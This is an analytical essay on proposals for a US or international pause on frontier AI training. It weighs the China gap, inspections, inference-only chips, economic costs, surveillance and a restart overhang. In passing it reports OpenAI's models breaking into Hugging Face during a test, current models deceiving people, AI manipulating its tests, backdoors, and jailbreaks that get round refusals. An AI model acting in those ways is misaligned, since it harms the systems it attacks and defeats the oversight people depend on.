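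In late 2024, Xi and President Biden set a small precedent by agreeing that only a human should be able to launch a nuclear strike, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. But that promise was about how each country runs its own forces, and neither had to admit an inspector or give up a product, as a pause would require. The think tank IFP recommends an intermediate step, in which the two countries would write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify limits. They could do this before either decided to pause, which would shorten the delay if an accident changed their minds.

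Accidents can raise estimates of *p*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, Axios reports. Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster AI development, began to talk about pacing it. A government might raise its estimate in the same way, but the first serious accident may not be small.

### How long could the US pause alone?

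A pause by the US alone would shrink its lead over China. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If the gap is still about seven months and China keeps up its pace, Anthropic's six-week delay would leave a lead of more than five months, even if every American company did the same. A six-month pause would leave about one month, and a year-long pause would put the US about five months behind.

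Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, thinks the US has much less room than this. In November 2025 he said that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that it was vital for America to win by racing ahead. If he is right, even a short pause would give away the lead. Nvidia sells chips to the businesses that would have to stop, so Huang isn't a neutral judge, and Epoch AI's measurements don't support a gap that small. But nobody can be sure how large the gap is between unreleased models.

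The American lead in chips is much larger. By Epoch AI's count, China has only about 5.5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, although smuggling makes the true share uncertain. The shortage slows Chinese companies by limiting how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve, but it doesn't rule out a single very large training run. A tenth of China's known chips, or 112,000, could repeat the estimated training of Grok 4 in about four months if they were as fast as H100s and ran at 40 percent of their top speed. China can therefore be only a few months behind in models despite its small share of the world's chips.

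China might also slow down as it catches up. Some of its progress comes from copying, and Amodei's complaint about distillation implies that Chinese developers learn from American models. If American companies stopped releasing better ones, Chinese companies would have to find the next improvements themselves. But Beijing might also see the pause as an opportunity and spend more, so the seven months are best treated as a rough midpoint.

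The benefit to the US of a pause may depend on how early it begins. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a developer whose danger accumulates over time, partly from the model it already has and partly from each step to a more capable one. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the running total during the wait, because the early model is not very dangerous. It reduces the danger added afterward by 0.201, so the total falls by about 0.17. The benefit shrinks as the pause is delayed, reaching zero for a pause that begins at about 13 months. A pause that begins later than that raises the total, because the developer spends the wait with a more dangerous model.

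But the same pause uses 12 months of lead, which is probably more than the US has. The developer in the model would become safer, but a less careful rival might overtake it. A unilateral pause therefore makes most sense if it is early and short, and if the US uses the time for safety research or negotiation. The AI Futures Project's plan to stop first and resume if talks fail meets these conditions, but Krueger's indefinite pause doesn't unless China joins within months.

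Krueger could reply that a lead in building something uncontrollable is worth nothing. An American pause would still postpone superintelligence until Chinese companies built it, and given his estimate of the danger, a seven-month delay might be worth having. But the benefit would be temporary, and it would matter little to a government that thinks AI can be controlled.

### Inspections between rivals

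The second claim, that countries could verify an international pause, can hold even if those countries are not friendly. Each government has to want the other to stop more than it wants to continue. Each also has to let inspectors in, and the inspectors have to find cheating before the cheater benefits from it. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as evidence that this can work. It argues that Iran was a more difficult and less trustworthy partner for the US than China would be, and that the deal broke down for political reasons largely unrelated to its design.

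The history mostly supports this. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits when the US withdrew in 2018. So with inspections, neither side has to trust that the other is obeying, but each still has to trust the other to stay in the agreement. China has reason to worry about that too, because an American president could sign a pause in 2027 and a successor could abandon it in 2029, by which time China might have given up much of its capacity to train models.

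Wagman would ask for less at first. The two countries would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help or trying to manipulate its tests in more sophisticated ways. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or stop specified kinds of work. A government that thinks the danger is remote could accept this agreement because it would expect never to have to stop. But many of the signs would first appear inside a company, where foreign inspectors would have more trouble seeing them than a data center's power supply. Each government would also have a reason to dispute a warning that required it to stop first.

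### Chips for a country nobody trusts

Krueger's third claim is strongest for the chips China imports. The companies that dominate the supply chain for the best chips are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. This fact is the advocates' main answer to the objection about China, and *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* and PauseAI both rely on it. The six countries' governments could agree to limit chip sales to China to inference-only chips. They wouldn't need a promise from Beijing, because a buyer couldn't turn these chips into good training chips.

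Inference-only chips would also make the end of an agreement less dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused during an international pause could make AI advance very fast once the pause ended. Ten years of making ordinary chips for monitored data centers would leave both countries with an enormous stock ready for training, and making inference-only chips instead would add far less to that stock.

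These benefits would come slowly, because new AI chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. Until then, the third claim can't be true unless the second is.

Chips made in China are a bigger problem. Foreign suppliers can't control which chip designs SMIC makes for Huawei. *The Closing Window* proposes tracking chip production closely so that new chips go only to monitored data centers, which would require inspectors inside the factories. Suppose a Chinese factory processes 50,000 wafers a month and secretly diverts two percent of them to training chips. If each wafer yields 30 working chips, each a third as fast as an H100, the diverted wafers would produce the equivalent of 10,000 H100s a month. Two months of this would roughly match the 20,200 chips that inspectors could miss under Krueger's 99.9 percent figure. Inspectors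 would have to account for wafers to within much less than two percent, including those the factory says it scrapped.

Washington wouldn't rely on Chinese inspectors alone, and Beijing would suspect American inspectors of stealing manufacturing secrets or helping to plan the next export controls. Joint teams, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would let each side see what the other saw. An international agency could instead send inspectors from countries that make no advanced chips, but it would have to train them, because most people who understand advanced chip factories have worked for one of the companies involved.

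China would ask for the same access in return. Its inspectors would need to confirm that Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories had switched to inference-only chips. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so an agreement would have to settle who invites the inspectors and whose law protects them. These questions could delay a pause for years.

If China refused inspections, the US and its allies could cut off chips, machines, spare parts and repairs. This would slow Chinese production but give Beijing another reason to build its own supply chain. Chinese officials already describe such controls as containment. The cutoff needs no trust in China, but it closely resembles the export controls that angered Beijing in September. Krueger's plan also covers Chinese factories, which requires Beijing's consent, and using a cutoff to force that consent could make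 it harder to get.

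## What would a pause cost, and what is said against pausing at all?

Krueger says his plan could stop AI development without "tanking the U.S. economy". People could keep using current models and factories could keep making chips, so much of the AI business would survive. But companies are also investing because they expect AI to keep improving, and that spending would lose much of its purpose as soon as a pause became law.

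### How much of the economy depends on AI?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts this at nearly three times the level of two years ago. The totals include some spending abroad and some that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

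Estimates of AI's share of the US economy depend on what they include. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives about 0.8 percent of GDP for the first quarter of 2026. That estimate, published by Epoch AI, includes data center construction, networking equipment and the part of computer spending that exceeds its earlier trend. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* gives about 3.5 percent because it includes all investment in computers and software, only part of which is for AI.

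Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, and investment in information processing equipment rose 37.4 percent, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). In *The Daily Spark* (Slok, 2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 65 percent of growth over three quarters. *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts AI's share at about a third. The economist Menzie Chinn estimates a contribution close to zero in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026).

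Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion for the investment and subtract $1 billion for the import, so GDP doesn't change. Slok acknowledges that his estimate doesn't subtract imports. Chinn subtracts them and finds that AI investment and AI imports nearly canceled each other out in the third quarter.

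Halting purchases of imported chips would therefore take little from GDP directly. The larger direct loss would be in work done in the United States, such as building data centers and power stations. Chinn's breakdown doesn't count that work as AI spending. Some of the workers could move to other projects. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) that the boom is drawing construction workers away from other building, and that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Rainey also blames data centers for a 3.3 percent fall in housing investment in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), though Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

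A fall in the stock market is probably a bigger danger than the lost construction. According to Slok's *The impact of AI on the economy and financial markets*, the ten largest companies make up almost 40 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Not all ten are AI companies, but several of the largest have staked enormous sums on AI. Baker thinks rising share prices have also kept consumers spending.

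If a pause halved the value of those ten companies and nothing else changed, the index would fall by about 20 percent. If American households owned $50 trillion of shares and lost the same proportion, they would be $10 trillion poorer. A typical estimate is that households spend three cents less a year for each dollar they lose, so consumption would fall by $300 billion a year, or about one percent of GDP. That is more than all the AI infrastructure investment Juniewicz counted, and it leaves out any effect on banks or on companies that had borrowed to build.

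A crash could also happen without a pause. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that lower expectations of AI profits could reduce investment and set off an abrupt fall in markets. In November, Asian chip stocks headed for their worst week since March 2020 in a sell-off that followed Anthropic's stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If AI shares are overpriced, a pause would bring forward some losses that investors would suffer anyway.

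### What would survive a hardwired pause?

| Part of the AI business | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, coding tools and other uses of approved current models | Continues |
| Existing data centers | Continue running models, eventually on new chips |
| Sales of AI chips | Stop for training chips, then resume once factories can make inference-only ones |
| Training of more capable models | Stops |
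| New data centers planned for future models | Many lose their purpose |
| Share prices that assume much better AI | Fall |

Inference, which would survive a pause, uses a growing share of AI compute. Deloitte estimated that it used a third in 2023 and half in 2025, and projected two thirds for 2026, according to Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware*. If spending divides the same way, training accounts for about 0.3 percent of GDP on Juniewicz's measure. But sales of chips for inference would also stop until inference-only chips were ready, unless governments allowed ordinary chips in the meantime.

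Replacing old chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $600 billion to replace, somewhat less than the four companies' capital spending this year. Companies replace their chips every few years anyway, so replacing them gradually would cost much less than replacing them all at once.

The companies would still have to pay for what they had already built. The five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). During a pause, those profits would have to come from existing models.

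A pause would also save the companies money. EconoTimes reports on a Federal Reserve note suggesting that companies may be spending so heavily because they expect one winner to take the whole market. If so, each is spending partly to keep up with the others, and a halt that applied to all of them would let them stop without changing who was ahead. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, raise the possibility that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown more for financial reasons than for safety.

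Krueger's claim is therefore plausible for a pause that Congress announces well in advance and phases in as the new chips become available. It is much less plausible for the immediate pause he wants, which could cause a recession through the stock market even if every chatbot kept working. But a pause in 2029 might do more economic damage than one in 2027. In Apollo's *Tail Risks Rising*, Slok notes that AI spending contributes more and more to growth, so a disappointment would make a recession more likely.

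### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, the day before Fortune published Krueger's article, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He runs the Center for AI Safety and, according to the panel's moderator, had been advising several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks used to favor narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. "We're going to need a more blunt intervention," he said.

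Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, answered that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The smaller the operations that inspectors have to find, the more surveillance a pause needs. For new chips, they could concentrate on a few companies. *AI Breakout Time* points out that a $400 million sale of a lithography machine is much easier to trace than a $40,000 sale. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* similarly argues for targeting chip factories because they are harder to hide than data centers. Once a bank had inference-only chips, nobody would need to watch its computers to know that it wasn't training a frontier model. Hodak's objection is therefore weaker against a hardwired pause than against a ban on training that left ordinary chips in use.

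Existing chips would need closer monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests software that infers what a chip is doing from its power draw, its memory use and the organization using it. This might distinguish training from inference without reading anyone's conversations, but a government would still learn a lot about what companies do with their computers.

The pause would also have to cover smaller machines as training methods improved. Even if methods became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, because researchers had fewer chips for experiments, work that took 16 chips at the start would fit on one after seven years. Inspectors could cope with a few thousand data centers, but not with every powerful home computer.

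A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten predicted that a world in this position would redesign its phone and laptop chips so that they couldn't train AI, and nobody would need to monitor their owners. One reader found this especially frightening and did not want hardware that restricts what people can do on their own computers. Such chips would be a real loss of freedom, including for students and hobbyists who train small, harmless models, though a smaller loss than constant monitoring.

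The plan would also concentrate power. Whoever approves models would decide which AI the world may use. The companies that own the approved models would face no new competitors, because a startup with a better idea could not train a model to challenge them. A data center that had bought chips with one company's weights built in could not switch those chips to another's. Governments could cap prices or make companies license their models to rivals, but that would give officials even more control.

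Not pausing may concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the company, or a government that controlled the company, could become far more powerful than any licensing authority. Advocates of a pause accept a known concentration of power to avoid a larger one that may never happen. The chip plan reduces the need to watch people who use AI, but it worsens the problem of who controls AI.

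### Would medicine and science have to wait?

An AI pause would delay any medical advances that depended on more capable models. Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Constantin, Hendrycks also said that the leading laboratories other than Google give healthcare little attention because they earn their money from coding, and that some have only one person working on it, or nobody.

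The size of those teams reflects what the companies prioritize now, but a hospital or drug company can use a general model that no healthcare team built. A future general model might also contribute more to medicine than any narrow one. The exemption would therefore preserve only some of the benefits.

Inference-only chips would make the exemption harder to apply. Under an ordinary limit on training, a regulator could simply permit a protein model. With inference-only chips, permission would not be enough, because the developer would also need chips that can train. Governments would have to keep some of these under guard, and scientists would have to apply to use them.

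Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much a pause reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would immediately prevent half of these deaths, an assumption very generous to the objection, and that a pause delayed this by ten years. The pause would then lead to 300 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, it would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by just under four percentage points. Krueger thinks extinction is more likely than not on the present course, so he could support a pause even on these assumptions, but someone who puts the whole risk at one percent could not.

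The calculation counts only people alive today, and it holds only if the pause reduces the risk rather than just postponing it. If researchers learned nothing in ten years and the companies then resumed, the world would have gained little more than a delay in exchange for the 300 million deaths.

### What a critic expected in 2023

People have long disputed whether researchers would learn enough during a pause. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause was likely to backfire. Belrose thought researchers could already align OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best public model, fairly well. They made progress by trying a method, seeing how a model behaved and correcting what went wrong. Belrose argued that a pause would leave them testing ideas on models too weak for them to learn much more. Belrose cited the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study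 and did mostly theoretical work that, in Belrose's view, achieved little.

That premise no longer holds. Amodei also thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, but current models deceive people, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Researchers now have plenty of dangerous behavior to study without building anything more capable. Hendrycks suggests that companies use a pause to make their models more reliable, remove hidden backdoors and block jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.

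Part of the objection remains, because a method that makes today's models honest might fail on a much more capable one, and researchers could not find out without training it. The chip plan could also make their work harder. Testing a safety method often requires retraining a model, which an inference-only chip is designed not to do. Researchers may also need to examine the model's internal calculations, and a chip with permanent weights might output only text. They would therefore need access to the guarded training chips, and a government worried about cheating might allow them very little.

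Belrose's second argument was that AI would probably advance gradually if nobody interfered. Each model would be only a little more capable than the last, so researchers could use each one to help check the next. Gradual progress is less certain now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and Amodei says AI is speeding up its own development. If progress is about to accelerate anyway, continuing doesn't guarantee the small steps Belrose wanted to protect.

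Two of Belrose's other concerns are as serious as they were in 2023. Some countries might refuse to join, and the researchers who cared least about safety would then move there. And an international body strong enough to enforce a pause everywhere might become a permanent tyranny.

### Could progress jump when the pause ends?

Belrose also warned of a hardware overhang, in which better and cheaper chips accumulate during a pause and all become available for training when it ends. Belrose expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. A reader responding to AI Impacts, a research group, suggested that AI might be unusually prone to a sudden jump after a pause. Many technologies advance only as fast as research on them, but AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper even if nobody was building frontier models.

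Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would leave chip development alone. Krueger's plan would not, and its clearest advantage over an ordinary ban on training is that it would leave far fewer training chips. Companies would have to design and then make new ones, so the supply would grow gradually over several years.

Chipmakers would still improve their technology during the pause. The denser circuits, faster memory and better packaging they developed for inference-only chips would also go into the first new training chips. Each new training chip could be far better than an H100, although there would be few of them at first.

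During a pause, ideas would build up faster than hardware. If better methods made chips 1.5 times as productive each year, after ten years the same chips could do the work of 58 times as many. Inference-only chips don't prevent this, and they could make it worse by giving researchers cheap access to models that help them find new methods.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes approving only models that can't do such research. A developer could remove the relevant material from the training data, make an existing model "unlearn" it, or train the model to refuse. But AI research uses much of the same programming and mathematics as other work, so a developer whose model was bad at both would lose many customers. If the model were only trained to refuse, users might get around the refusals with clever requests.

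Governments could instead raise the limit on training gradually when they lifted the pause, perhaps allowing runs three times as large each year. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this so carefully. Even if they removed the limit all at once, slow chip production would delay the largest runs until factories had made enough chips.

### Would it ever end?

The slow restart that makes ending a hardwired pause safer also makes it harder. A vote is enough to lift an ordinary ban on training. If a vote lifted a hardwired pause after ten years, companies would still have almost nothing to train on, and many of the engineers who had designed training chips would have retired or changed fields. Some people, such as the owners of approved models and the officials who approve them, would also have reasons to keep the pause going.

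Krueger would rather a pause last too long than end too soon. If superintelligence would kill everyone, this is sensible. But if researchers solved the safety problem in year six and governments kept the pause until year 30, the lost benefits could be enormous. A law could reduce this danger by stating what evidence would end the pause and by keeping a small, inspected production line for training chips. The line would make restarting faster, but it would also be an obvious starting point for a government that wanted to cheat.

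A pause may be more likely to fail slowly than to last permanently. As training methods improved, fewer chips would be enough to break it, and *The Closing Window* rates a shift to new AI methods as almost impossible to reverse. Governments might then have to choose between abandoning the pause and extending surveillance to ordinary computers. This is the chip plan's most serious unsolved weakness, because changing hardware does little to stop people from developing new methods.

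### Preparing society instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that slow adaptation by people and organizations will limit how fast society changes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They allow that AI may automate AI research, but don't assume that this would produce superintelligence.

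They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they consider resilience the most neglected protection against AI's dangers. To become more resilient, a hospital might keep tested backups and practice treating patients without computers. Such measures could have helped the University of New Mexico's hospitals in October, whether or not AI played any part in the attack on them. In biosecurity, companies that make DNA to order could check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus.

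These measures need no agreement with China and no new chips. They would also help against existing models, which a pause would leave in use. At the DealBook Summit, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face described how his company had used AI to fight back against OpenAI's models. Defenders may sometimes need the most capable models available, and a pause would keep both defenders and attackers from getting better ones.

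Resilience work can continue during a pause. Hendrycks wants AI companies to help repair critical infrastructure while training is on hold, and hospitals and power companies would have more time to prepare if attackers' models stopped improving. The two sides disagree mainly about whether preparation can be enough. If Krueger is right about superintelligence, no backup system or virus screening would protect people from it for long. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that institutions will determine how fast AI changes the world, a pause would impose large costs to prevent a danger that society could have managed as the danger developed. AI's progress on open-ended work would help settle this. A system that passes every test with a checkable answer but can't run a long research project on its own is much less likely to design a successor beyond human control.
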